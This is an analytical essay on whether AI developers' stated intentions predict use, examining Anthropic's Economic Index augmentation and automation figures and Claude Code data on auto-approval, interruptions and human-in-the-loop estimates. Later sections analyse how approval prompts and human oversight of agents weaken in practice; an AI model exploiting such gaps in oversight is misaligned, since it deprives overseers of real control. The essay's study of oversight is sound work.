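# Do AI developers' stated intentions predict how their products are used?

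## What developers say, and how use is measured

AI developers publish statements about what their products are for. They typically describe tools that help people rather than replace them, with a human checking anything important. Some developers also publish usage data, which record what people do with a product rather than what they or the developer say about it. Employers, regulators and workers make plans based on the statements, which usually come out before the data, so it matters whether the statements predict use.

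Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls its agents collaborators. Agents are AI systems with tools that let them act, for example by running code or sending messages. In figures Anthropic published in June 2026, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in its chat app and Cowork, an agent for office tasks. In Claude Code, an agent for programmers, the median session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt, though the requests were similar. A prediction based only on the word "collaborators" would have been roughly right for the first figure and far off for the second.

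Economists call it augmentation when a person works with the AI on a task, and automation when the person hands the task over with little further input. Most of developers' promises about the role of people amount to claims about the balance between the two.

### Four kinds of statement

Such claims take several forms, and they go wrong in different ways.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which noted that people were then using AI mainly for augmentation. Companies' use would tip more and more towards automation, and Amodei expected this in "as little as a couple of years or less". That falls due around May 2027, and it can simply turn out wrong. (Checking it will be messier than it looks, since he named no share of use that would count as having tipped.)

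A design aim is a claim about how a product ought to work. In August 2025, Anthropic wrote in *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* that humans should keep control over how agents pursue their goals, particularly before high-stakes decisions. At that time, Claude Code could read files freely by default but had to ask for approval before it changed code or systems. An aim like this can fail even when the product works as designed. Anthropic reported in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) that when a task takes dozens of actions, the repeated approval prompts become a nuisance and users sometimes stop paying attention to them. The prompts then no longer provide human oversight, which is a person's real ability to notice, judge and stop or correct what the system does.

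Rules in the terms of use are a different kind of statement, because users can ignore them. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, such as employment, law and medicine, without human review. Customers may break that rule without OpenAI noticing, and OpenAI can also rewrite it. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, an earlier version barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The November wording is narrower, barring people from "building or offering AI tools" that give others such advice, so the two versions apply differently to someone who asks ChatGPT about their own lawsuit. OpenAI's changelog has fourteen entries since February 2021, so anyone comparing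 the rule with users' behaviour has to establish which version was in force at the time.

Developers also describe their products in marketing language, which appears in policy documents as well as advertisements. In the same August 2025 framework, Anthropic invited readers to think of an agent as a "virtual collaborator" that can independently handle a complex project from start to finish while the user attends to other things. It is hard to see what pattern of use would show this to be false, because "collaborator" suggests working together while the rest of the description is about handing work over, and a user who does either fits it. This vagueness makes the description less informative.

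One web page thus contained both a design aim about human control and a description of work going ahead without the human, so each sentence has to be classified separately.

### Developers have promised replacement too

Developers have not described augmentation as their only aim, so an automated conversation does not necessarily go against their stated intentions. OpenAI says in its Charter, which it adopted in 2018 and still posts, that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Systems that outperform people need not replace them, but the definition would be an odd way to describe an assistant.

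OpenAI's newer statements lean the other way. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the mission, omits the definition, and describes empowering people to achieve their goals. Six weeks later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". The same post lists an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's three main goals. They believe that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research, in tandem with its staff. The two passages are compatible, mostly because the first rejects only the complete automation of everything. A company could automate nine-tenths of its work and still stand by that sentence, so it rules out very few ways of using AI.

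The same problem is more serious for Anthropic, which has made public statements in both directions. Amodei told Axios in the May 2025 interview that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. About three months earlier, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), a paper that lists him as an author, had found slightly more augmentation than automation among Claude's users. The two are compatible, because the paper describes use in one period and the forecast is about a later one. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, described Amodei as changing the narrative by May 2026. In July, Fortune (2026) reported an essay by the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, arguing that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment.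 With so many statements available, a critic or an admirer can wait for the data and then pick the one that suits them, so a fair test has to choose the statement before the data come in.

Amodei's warning is also hard to judge as a forecast because it was meant to prompt action that could change the outcome. He said he was speaking out to jar the government and other AI companies into preparing, and he suggested policies to reduce the harm, including a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue each time someone pays to use a model. If people acted on the warning and prevented the job losses, his forecast would be wrong because the warning had worked. The window he gave runs to 2030, so a calm labour market in mid-2026 counts against only the early end of his range.

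### From conversations to percentages

A usage figure such as "57% augmentation" depends on a long series of choices. The best documented are those behind Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports, begun in February 2025, on how people use Claude across occupations and countries. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool used for the reports, also called Clio, which has Claude read and group conversations so that no employee has to.

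For the first report, Handa and colleagues sampled one million conversations from free and Pro accounts on Claude.ai, and nearly all of their main results come from the week of 16 to 23 December 2024. They left out business customers, including everyone who reaches Claude through the API, which companies use to build a model into their own software. The original augmentation figure therefore describes individuals chatting in the week before Christmas. Anthropic (2026) added a million API transcripts for its January edition, and by June the company had replaced week-long samples with continuous ones. The timing of a sample affects the results. In the June data, personal use rose from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

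Claude then labels each conversation by answering set questions about it. A model used this way is called a classifier. In the 2025 study, the first question was whether the conversation possibly involved an occupational task, which is a low bar. Of the conversations that passed, 23% were still not work, and a person planning their own meals was counted under the tasks of dietitians.

The team then matched each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which breaks jobs down into short task statements. The full list of 19,530 tasks was too long to fit into the model's input, so Handa and colleagues had Claude arrange it as a tree, with 12 broad groups at the top, 474 narrower ones in the middle and the tasks at the bottom. For each conversation, Claude started at the top and chose the best branch at each level. When several occupations shared a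 task, the team divided that task's conversations equally among them, so 200 conversations on a task shared by four occupations counted as 50 for each.

Last, they grouped the results for privacy, dropping any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five separate accounts. Clio also instructs the model to omit private details when it summarises a conversation and again when it describes a group of conversations. In a final audit, a model deletes any group description that still contains private details. In a check on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the final groups. The privacy protection also removes rare uses from the published data, and some of the uses that matter most for safety may well be rare.

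Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics, and it recovered the right category 94% of the time, against 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are harder to classify. Handa and colleagues checked 150 by hand for each kind of label. They judged 86% of the O*NET tasks acceptable, and agreed with Claude's choice in 90.7% of cases for the labels that separate augmentation from automation. These conversations came from users who had submitted feedback, and Handa and colleagues acknowledged that such users probably differ from the rest. An error rate of about one in eleven for the augmentation and automation labels is respectable, and some of those errors don't affect the headline split because they confuse two kinds of automation. But if the remaining errors ran mostly one way, they could shift the split by several points, so a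 lead of two or three points is too small to rely on.

The labels themselves are five patterns of collaboration. The examples in this table follow those that Handa and colleagues gave.

| Pattern | What happens | Example request | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user delegates the whole task with minimal interaction | Format this technical documentation in Markdown | Automation |
| Feedback loop | The user relays results from outside, and Claude keeps going until the task is done | Fix the error in this Python script; now there is a different error | Automation |
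| Task iteration | User and Claude refine a piece of work together | Draft a marketing strategy; good, now add concrete metrics | Augmentation |
| Learning | The user wants knowledge or an explanation | Explain how neural networks work | Augmentation |
| Validation | The user has done the work and asks Claude to check it | Is the logic of this database query correct? | Augmentation |

Newcomers are likely to misread "validation", which means Claude checking the person's work. No pattern records a person checking Claude's work, except where dissatisfaction with a draft shows up as another round of iteration. This is a large gap for anyone interested in the promise that a human will check what matters, and better classifiers would not close it, because most checking happens outside the chat window. Handa and colleagues could not see whether users edited an answer, compared it with other sources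 or pasted it straight into a document. They pointed out that unseen editing would make the true share of augmentation higher than their figure. Any answers pasted without editing would not support the claim that people stay involved.

The patterns are also less distinct than they look in the table. In 2025 the feedback loop consisted mainly of programmers passing error messages back to Claude. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic illustrated the same pattern with a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. That is hard to distinguish from the marketing strategy example above, which counts as augmentation. The email example may just be imprecise, but if the classifier also labels such conversations as feedback loops, part of any change in the automation share between 2025 and 2026 comes from a change in labelling.

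"Automation" here has a narrower meaning than in economics, where it refers to technology substituting for human labour. If an office worker has Claude reformat a document in one go, the conversation counts as automated even though she keeps her job. As Handa and colleagues noted, automating a simple task can make a person more capable when the task is part of a larger piece of work that the person directs. The percentages describe how people talk to Claude, and other evidence is needed to show whether employers then need fewer of those people.

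### What it takes to predict use

A forecast can be compared directly with figures like these. A design aim or a rule must first be restated as the forecast it implies, for example that people will look at what they approve, or that customers will have a reviewer check the model's output before making a decision. There are then four questions to ask about the forecast.

A stated intention that predicts use should get the direction right. If a developer describes a product as a partner in people's work, most work use should look like partnership, or at least be moving that way. The statement should also get the size of the change about right. Most statements fail this test because they include no figure; "more and more" could mean a rise of two points or forty. The statement should also still be right a year later, which is difficult when the products change so quickly. Anthropic wrote in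 June 2026 that most Claude use had been conversational only a year before, and that sessions now increasingly consisted of long tasks run by agents.

The remaining condition is that the statement should predict use better than a guess based only on the product's default settings. A chat window stops after every answer and waits for a reply, so someone who knew only this would guess that people go back and forth in it. Software that calls a model through the API often runs with no person present, so they would guess automation. Anthropic attributed the dominance of automated use in its API traffic to that traffic's "programmatic nature". A stated intention that does no better than this guess doesn't help predict use, even if it turns out to be true.

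There is some evidence that the type of product could rival developers' stated intentions as a predictor of use. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic had a classifier rate how much decision-making users left to Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task, and the rest came from their producing different things. Claude Code sessions run on Anthropic's most capable models far more often, which might have explained the gap, but it was still 0.26 points among conversations served by the mid-range Sonnet model. Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model.

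Someone who wants to hand over a job may open Claude Code for that reason, so these numbers cannot prove that the settings cause the delegation. But the guess only requires that settings and behaviour be correlated. Anthropic's web page for the Economic Index describes the split between augmentation and automation as whether people "prefer to collaborate with, or delegate to, Claude". "Prefer" may be too strong a word, because the choice varies so much with the product a person is using.

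Design aims fare worst in the comparison with defaults, because a developer usually builds the aim into the settings. In August 2025, Claude Code asked for permission before it changed anything, and anyone who knew that could have predicted many approvals without reading anything about human control. Counting approvals therefore cannot show that Anthropic's aim predicted anything. The part of the aim that goes beyond the settings is the idea that the person clicking "yes" has considered the action and would sometimes click "no". Testing that requires records of what people do when the prompt appears.

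## Claude in chat and through the API: the claim of augmentation

When Anthropic launched the Economic Index in February 2025, it wrote that AI use "leans more toward augmentation (57%)" than toward automation (43%). Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) quoted the sentence in full. The claim was about AI use in general, but Handa and colleagues had studied only individuals chatting on free and Pro accounts.

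The line is a measurement, not a promise. But it put a number on the idea of Claude as a collaborator, and someone planning in 2025 could reasonably have used it as a rough forecast that most use would continue to look like people working with Claude. In May 2025, Amodei forecast instead that companies' use would shift towards automation. Anthropic has published five more reports since the first, enough to start checking both forecasts.

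### The split over six reports

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) was the first edition to cover the API. It reported that in August 2025 automation led augmentation in chat for the first time, so augmentation must still have led in March 2025. The March split is in a separate file of Anthropic's public dataset, *EconomicIndex* (2025). The exact chat split for the August sample comes from the next edition, in which Anthropic (2026) gave the changes in percentage points. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that augmentation had increased slightly, but showed the split only in a chart. PPC Land, a marketing news site, put augmentation at 53%, and *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), an online summary by Business Data Solutions, gave 53% augmentation to 44% automation.

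| Report | Data from | Chat sample | Augmentation in chat | Automation in chat | Automation in API traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | December 2024 and January 2025 | Free and Pro | 57% | 43% | Not covered |
| March 2025 | February and March 2025 | Claude.ai | Ahead | Behind | Not covered |
| September 2025 | 4–11 August 2025 | Free and Pro | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| January 2026 | 13–20 November 2025 | Free, Pro and Max | 52% | 45% | About 75% |
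| March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | Claude.ai | 53% | 44% | Fell sharply; no figure in the main text |
| June 2026 | Spring 2026, sampled continuously | Chat and Cowork | No overall split in the main text | No overall split in the main text | No overall split in the main text |

The first row adds up to 100% and the later ones don't because the denominators differ. In the data documentation (Baselight hosts a copy), the automation share is a percentage of the conversations that the classifier could label. The later reports count every conversation, including the 3% or 4% that fit none of the five patterns. In January 2026 Anthropic restated the first split on this second basis as 56% augmentation and 41% automation. Measured this way throughout, augmentation went from 56% to 47%, then 52%, then 53%. Over a little more than a year, augmentation fell by three points and automation rose by three.

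The original claim has held up fairly well for chat. Augmentation led automation in four of the five samples where the order is known, and the exception, August 2025, depends on which model labelled the conversations. Appel and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, whereas the March 2025 report had used Sonnet 3.7. When they also labelled the August conversations with Sonnet 3.7, automation came out at 45% instead of 49%. With automation at 45%, augmentation would still have led unless more than a tenth of conversations fitted no pattern, and under Sonnet 4 only 3.9% fitted none. So automation probably would not have overtaken augmentation under the older model. But Appel and colleagues found that directive use rose significantly under both models and across a wide range of occupations, so I would trust the direction of the change more than the reported crossover.

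Anthropic changed the classifier again, to Sonnet 4.5, for the November sample. Automation fell from 49% to 45%, a drop no larger than the four-point gap that swapping models had produced in August. Anthropic acknowledged the change in a footnote and described such effects as usually modest, but the footnote doesn't include results from rerunning the November conversations with the older model. Some of the reversal is probably real, since the directive share fell by seven points, from 39% to 32%, and the shift was spread across many kinds of work. With a million conversations, sampling error would move these percentages by only about a tenth of a point, so the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the labels and from who was using Claude that week.

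Anthropic's explanations for the two movements are hard to combine. In September, Appel and colleagues suggested that better models got things right the first time, or that users had grown more confident about delegating. The first idea had some support, since the share of tasks that involved creating new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6% while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. In January, Anthropic suggested that new features such as file creation and persistent memory might have made use more collaborative. Both explanations could be correct, but if product improvements can push the split either way, knowing that they are coming doesn't help predict it. Anthropic also wrote in January that the underlying trend was still towards automation, but the next sample moved a point away from it.

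### Whose work does chat augment?

These percentages pool work, coursework and personal chats, so a reader can't tell from them whether people using Claude for work mostly collaborate with it or mostly delegate to it. In the November 2025 sample, Anthropic classified 46% of chats as work, 19% as coursework and 35% as personal.

Anthropic attributed the one-point rise in augmentation in February 2026 to slightly more validation and learning. Over the same three months, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of chats, and the new personal queries included sports results, product comparisons and home maintenance. Asking Claude who won last night's match seems to fit the learning pattern, so it would count as augmentation. I suspect that part of the rise came from such questions. That would be a real change in how people use Claude, but it has little to do with whether AI helps workers or replaces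 them.

Since August 2025, the share of computer and mathematical tasks had also fallen by 18% in chat and risen by 14% in the API, where Anthropic now counts traffic from Claude Code. Anthropic described this as a shift in coding from augmentative use in chat to more automated workflows. If people who want to delegate work move to another product, the remaining chat use can look more collaborative even though nobody has become more collaborative.

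The best evidence for the collaborative picture comes from experienced users. In the February 2026 data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier delegated less than newer users, with directive shares of 29.4% and 38.1% respectively, according to Business Data Solutions. They also iterated more, and their conversations had a higher success rate (as judged by Claude), by about four percentage points after Anthropic controlled for the task, the model, the country and other factors. Anthropic wrote that this went against its suggestion a year earlier that experienced users might automate more. The results suggest that people don't simply hand over more as they get used to Claude. However, Anthropic warned that early adopters may be unusual and that people who had poor results may have left. I think the migration problem applies here too, since an experienced programmer may delegate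 all day in Claude Code and open the chat window only for things that need discussion.

### What the API figure said

The February 2025 claim was a poor predictor of business use. Appel and colleagues classified 77% of API use as automated in August 2025, and the share was still about three-quarters in November. In the November data, 64% of API records were directive, twice the share in chat. Anthropic classified 74% of API traffic as work, a higher share than in chat. Some of the tasks were routine office jobs that people usually associate with automation, such as writing personalised cold sales emails, sorting messages into categories and processing invoices.

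A small share of API traffic is enough to overturn the claim about "AI use". In the November samples, chat was 52% augmentation and 45% automation, while the API was 75% automation and at most 25% augmentation. If we combine them, automation leads once the API supplies more than about 12% of the total. Anthropic drew a million records from each product, so the samples don't show the true proportions. I think the API share is well above 12%, but that is only a guess.

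Even so, the 77% figure likely understates how much people are involved. A chat record is a whole conversation, while an API record is a single prompt and response, because API requests arrive with nothing to link them to earlier ones. If a company builds a help desk on Claude and a customer writes six messages, Anthropic's sample might include only one of them, which could easily look like a task that Claude completed in one go. An employee may also check each answer inside the company's own software, where Anthropic cannot see it. But seeing the full conversation wouldn't necessarily help the case for augmentation, because the person writing to the help desk is a customer, and the worker whose job is at stake may not be in the conversation.

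Automation in this sense also differs from giving Claude a lot of discretion. Anthropic's example is translating a paragraph into French, which is highly automated but leaves Claude few decisions. On Anthropic's separate autonomy scale, chat users left Claude slightly more of the decisions than API customers did. Much of the API traffic may be narrow tasks that Claude does alone within limits a programmer set in advance. Low autonomy is somewhat reassuring about control but not about jobs, because a firm can replace a good deal of clerical work with such tasks. Success rates were less reassuring, since Claude judged that it had succeeded in 49% of API records, compared with 67% of chats. Anthropic suggested that chat users may do better because they can clarify and correct as they go.

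The February 2026 figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic says in its opening summary that augmentation increased slightly in both chat and the API, but later reports that API automation "decreased sharply" and refers readers to an appendix. If both are true, a larger share of API records must have fitted none of the five patterns, since the shares add up to 100%. Claude Code may be the reason. It had grown to a large part of the API sample, and it splits a coding job into many small calls, each of which Anthropic's system labels separately. Because automation fell as this traffic grew, the fall doesn't show that businesses have started working more closely with Claude.

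That also makes Amodei's forecast hard to score. The first API sample came three months after he spoke and was already 77% automated, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with. The next sample was about the same, and Claude Code distorts the one after that. A guess based only on the products' default settings, with augmentation leading in chat and automation in the API, would have been more accurate than either statement. Up to November 2025, it would have been right about the API in both samples and wrong about chat at most once.

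### Which figure led

Anthropic reported the rise in automation openly. Appel and colleagues wrote near the top of the September 2025 report that users were "entrusting Claude with more autonomy", and they gave the 77% figure for businesses a few pages later, still in the introduction. Readers of the summary alone would have learned that the February statement no longer described chat and did not describe the API.

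The January 2026 edition uses less consistent wording. Anthropic announced that augmentation was "again dominant" in chat, where it led by 52% to 45%, and used the same word for automation in the API, where the lead was at least three to one. In the web summary, augmentation "edged" to just over half. In the PDF of the same edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) wrote that it "grew", and in the body of both versions it "jumped" by five points. None of this is false, but a reader who skims the headings will think the result is more settled than the numbers justify. The Decoder, a technology news site, covered it under the heading "Users shift back to collaboration over delegation".

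Two months later, The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* again focused on the chat figure. It mentions the small rise in augmentation on Claude.ai but leaves out the change in API automation, which is understandable because Anthropic had put the details in an appendix. Urwin (2026), in *AI Probably Won't Take Your Job*, wrote that experienced users were significantly more successful at "automating tasks". Anthropic's report found that these users were more successful but automated less.

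People also still cite old figures. In *AI at Work*, Poleg charts the automation share of what he calls workplace interactions and comments that use "still leans toward assisting people". His data end with the September 2025 release, in which Anthropic's chat figures put automation two points ahead of augmentation. He may have combined the categories differently. Anthropic's sample also included personal chats and coursework, not only workplace use.

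The main text of the June 2026 report no longer gives an overall split between augmentation and automation. It uses those categories only to compare groups of survey respondents. Anthropic explained that chat transcripts no longer capture how people use AI now that so many sessions are long agentic tasks, and it introduced other measures, such as what each conversation produces. Dropping the split is defensible, since one that pooled chat with Cowork would not have been comparable with the earlier ones. But it leaves readers without a current figure to compare with 57%, just when the products were changing fastest. Readers could look for the split in the monthly data Anthropic releases alongside the report, but most will probably keep quoting the last figure they saw.

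### When a reply counts as automation

All of these figures depend on Anthropic's decision to count feedback loops as automation, although a person replies at every turn. This is defensible, because a programmer who pastes in one error message after another contributes very little judgement, and a slightly better tool would collect the messages itself. But the programmer sees what is happening and can stop it, unlike someone who sends one instruction and leaves. Meanwhile, a single factual question counts as augmentation under the learning pattern, even if the person never replies. If the claim is that people stay involved, Anthropic's grouping does not measure this very well.

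Jadhav and Danve (2026) grouped the patterns differently in *The AI Skills Shift*. Using Anthropic's public data, they counted only directive use, at 21.3% of interactions, as automation and the other 78.7% as augmentation. Their augmentation figure included feedback loops, at 32.5% of all interactions, and learning, at 29.9%. Anthropic counts feedback loops as automation. With that grouping, the same data show 53.8% automation and 46.2% augmentation.

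In Anthropic's chat figures, subtracting the directive share from the automation share leaves about 14 percentage points of feedback loops in the first sample, 10 in August 2025 and 13 in November. For February 2026, Business Data Solutions gives about 12.

| Data | Augmentation as Anthropic defines it | Augmentation if feedback loops are included |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, December 2024 and January 2025 | 56% | 70% |
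| Chat, August 2025 | 47% | 57% |
| Chat, November 2025 | 52% | 65% |
| Chat, February 2026 | 53% | 65% |
| Jadhav and Danve's task data | 46% | 79% |

In chat, counting feedback loops as augmentation raises augmentation by 10 to 14 points, which is more than the largest change between any two of Anthropic's samples. The choice affects the pattern over time much less, since augmentation falls in August and partly recovers under either definition. But when feedback loops count as augmentation, automation never exceeds it.

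The effect in Jadhav and Danve's data is more than twice as large, but I don't think their number is reliable. They worked from 3,364 tasks and don't mention weighting them by number of conversations. In November 2025, the most common task in chat, modifying software to correct errors, accounted for 6% of conversations, or about 60,000 in a million. The rarest tasks that Anthropic publishes account for 15 in a million. An unweighted average would count the two equally, so we would learn very little from it about the typical conversation.

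They may instead have mixed up two columns. Their share for feedback loops is more than double the share in any of Anthropic's chat samples, and they describe the pattern as humans iteratively refining AI outputs, which sounds like task iteration. If they swapped the labels, the true share of feedback loops in their data is at most 16.3%, and augmentation under Anthropic's definition is at least 62.4%. The same file could then support an augmentation share of 46%, 62% or 79%, depending on the error and the definition. They also cite Anthropic's earlier work as showing that augmentation leads by roughly four to one, but its split of 57% to 43% is about 1.3 to one. They conclude that people overwhelmingly use AI to enhance human work, and they recommend that companies retrain staff instead of cutting jobs. The 78.7% figure doesn't support that recommendation, though it may be good advice.

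### What workers say about their own use

People tend to describe their own use as more collaborative than it appears in the logs. In December 2025 Anthropic published a study of 1,250 professionals, interviewed by its AI tool, Anthropic Interviewer. About 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentation and 35% as automation. Anthropic compared this with its August sample of chat logs, the most recent at the time, which showed 47% augmentation and 49% automation.

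The study's figure is a share of people and the logs' figure is a share of conversations, so the two can differ even if every worker reported accurately, though some may have overstated how collaboratively they use AI. Suppose two workers each hold five collaborative conversations in a week, and a third delegates 20 small jobs in separate conversations. Two-thirds of the workers augment, yet 20 of the 30 conversations are automated. Asking about AI's *main* role widens the gap further, because a person who delegates 40% of the time still counts wholly as augmentation.

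Also, the professionals were describing their jobs and could have had any AI product in mind, whereas the logs cover only Claude and include homework and personal questions. And a worker who has Claude draft a report in one go, then spends an hour rewriting it, would reasonably call that collaboration, but the rewriting isn't in the logs. So we can't tell how much of the 18-point difference is self-flattery. A better test would compare people's descriptions with their own sessions. Anthropic had the means to do so by June 2026, when it linked about 9,700 respondents' survey answers to their usage.

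### The same request in two products

The June 2026 report makes a better comparison, between products used for the same type of output. On the five-point autonomy scale, Claude Code scored higher than chat and Cowork for 26 of the 31 types of output. The difference was 0.53 points for scripts and code snippets, compared with an average of 0.37.

Most of the average gap came from people delegating more of the work on the same tasks, most clearly with blog posts. Under the five patterns, the typical 13 rounds in chat and Cowork would normally count as task iteration or a feedback loop, and the single prompt in Claude Code as directive. Two people could therefore ask Claude for much the same article and be counted on opposite sides of the split because they used different products.

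The autonomy gap of 0.37 points is hard to interpret in practical terms, and when Anthropic introduced the measure in January, it claimed only that the ratings were directionally accurate. The count of prompts is more concrete, though it leaves out any approvals the user clicked. People who write blog posts in a programming tool are also unusual. Some may have prepared files of instructions and examples that would have taken several rounds to explain in a chat, in which case they did part of the work before the session. I still expect most of the difference to remain after accounting for these problems, because the gap appears for so many kinds of output and persists when both products run on the same model.

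If this is right, the share of all Claude use that is augmentation depends heavily on how quickly people move from chat to agents. The February 2025 statement could not have reflected that, because its sample did not include Claude Code.

### Do people stay involved in higher-wage work?

Anthropic offers a more optimistic reading of the June data. It matched work conversations to occupations and compared those in the top third by wage with those in the bottom third. Conversations in the top third used 2.07 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic concluded that more production from Claude "does not mean less from the user", and that if people remain involved in the most valuable tasks, the pattern looks more like augmenting labour than displacing it.

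The data support part of this claim. If people were simply handing over high-wage work, we would expect those conversations to have fewer turns, but they have more. However, a bigger job in a chat window will usually take more turns whether or not the person adds anything important. Claude Code is the obvious place to test the claim because the user doesn't have to keep replying there, but Anthropic's comparison covers only chat and Cowork.

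The ratios also change when measured per unit of output. If Claude writes 1.34 times as much each turn, people in the higher-wage group take about a quarter fewer turns to get the same amount of text. They spend more effort on the whole conversation but less on each page of output. Whether total effort or effort per page matters depends on whether the extra output replaces something a colleague would have written, which the logs can't show.

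Another of Anthropic's results points towards more delegation. Across types of output in chat and Cowork, average autonomy and the typical number of tokens rise together, with a correlation of 0.68. Building an app is high on both measures, for example, and translation is low on both. High-wage occupations use more tokens partly because they produce more of the token-heavy outputs. Anthropic estimates that this accounts for 44% of the relationship between wages and tokens. So some of the work that makes high-wage conversations long is also work in which users leave more decisions to Claude. Anthropic's reading could still be right, because a correlation across outputs need not hold across occupations, and people can take part in a long conversation while delegating a lot within it. But the result does make the number of turns a weak measure of who is making the decisions.

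Anthropic's own definitions are another reason for the same doubt. Extra turns count here as evidence of augmentation, but in the Economic Index, going back and forth with Claude to finish a task may be a feedback loop, which counts as automation. The extra turns in high-wage conversations are evidence of augmentation only if they are mostly task iteration, learning or validation. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how often each of the five patterns occurs in each wage group, with Claude Code included.

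The wages are those of the occupation that normally does a task, so a student planning an advertising campaign could appear as a marketing manager on $80 an hour. The relationship between wages and token use is also noisy. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations matched to pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

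## Claude Code: people approving an agent's actions

Claude Code shows who decides more directly than the number of turns in a chat does. For its first eighteen months, it asked users for permission by default before changing files or running many kinds of command. Users could choose "Always allow" for actions they trusted. This default matched Anthropic's description at launch in February 2025 of "an active collaborator" that would work while "keeping you in the loop at every step". In *Claude Code*, an early guide for programmers, Anthropic called the approach "deliberately conservative" and gave safety as the reason.

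In August 2025, Anthropic stated the principle that people should control how an agent pursues their goals, especially when it takes high-stakes steps. Its example was an agent that finds a company overspending on software subscriptions. The company would probably want a person to approve before the agent starts cancelling them.

As a forecast, the launch description implies that people will take part in every step. The August principle implies only that they will be paying attention when a step matters. The default settings guaranteed plenty of approvals, so the number of approvals is less useful to know than how often people turned the prompts off, how often they said no, and what they did instead.

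### More auto-approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users by experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets Claude Code work without stopping for permission, about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

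Anthropic explained the two trends as a change in users' strategy. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. On this account, oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action.

The explanation is plausible, but the experienced users are an unusual group who may have wanted more autonomy from the start. The auto-approval data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before publication, so a user would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750. Anthropic also noted that because the product required approvals by default, part of the trend may come from people changing a setting they never liked.

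The rise in interruptions is harder to interpret than the rise in auto-approval. Users who still get prompts can refuse a bad step, but users who have turned prompts off can only interrupt, so we would expect the second group to interrupt more even if they were only as attentive as the first, or somewhat less so. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. And among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

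Users often interrupt Claude for reasons other than to correct it. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or correcting something, and in 17%, Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. In another 14%, the user had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the same mix holds for experienced users, they step in with context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

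The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which leaves little time for supervision. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. An interruption rate does not distinguish users who watched a long turn and saw nothing wrong from users who were away.

On complex tasks, Claude also stopped on its own more often than people interrupted it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic considered these stops an important kind of oversight but said that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Such oversight depends on the model's judgement about when a person is needed, so it is weakest when the model is wrong but shows no doubt.

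### "Appeared to have a human in the loop"

For the same study, Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made through its public API. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as editing a file or sending a message. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

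"Appeared" matters because Claude judged each call separately, from the customer's instructions to the model and the conversation up to that point. As with the Economic Index data, API requests can't be linked into sessions, so Anthropic could not follow a whole job to see whether anyone had looked at it. In a sample Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. This can happen when a transcript contains a person's words only because the agent is moderating or analysing them. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

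The 73% figure could also understate human review, since later review in a customer's own software is again invisible. It is an upper limit only on the calls in which a person was visibly taking part. The number of calls a person checked could be far lower or, if later review is common, higher. One of Anthropic's footnotes confusingly gives 80% as the upper bound on direct human oversight, but that is the share of calls with any safeguard, including restricted permissions, which don't require a person.

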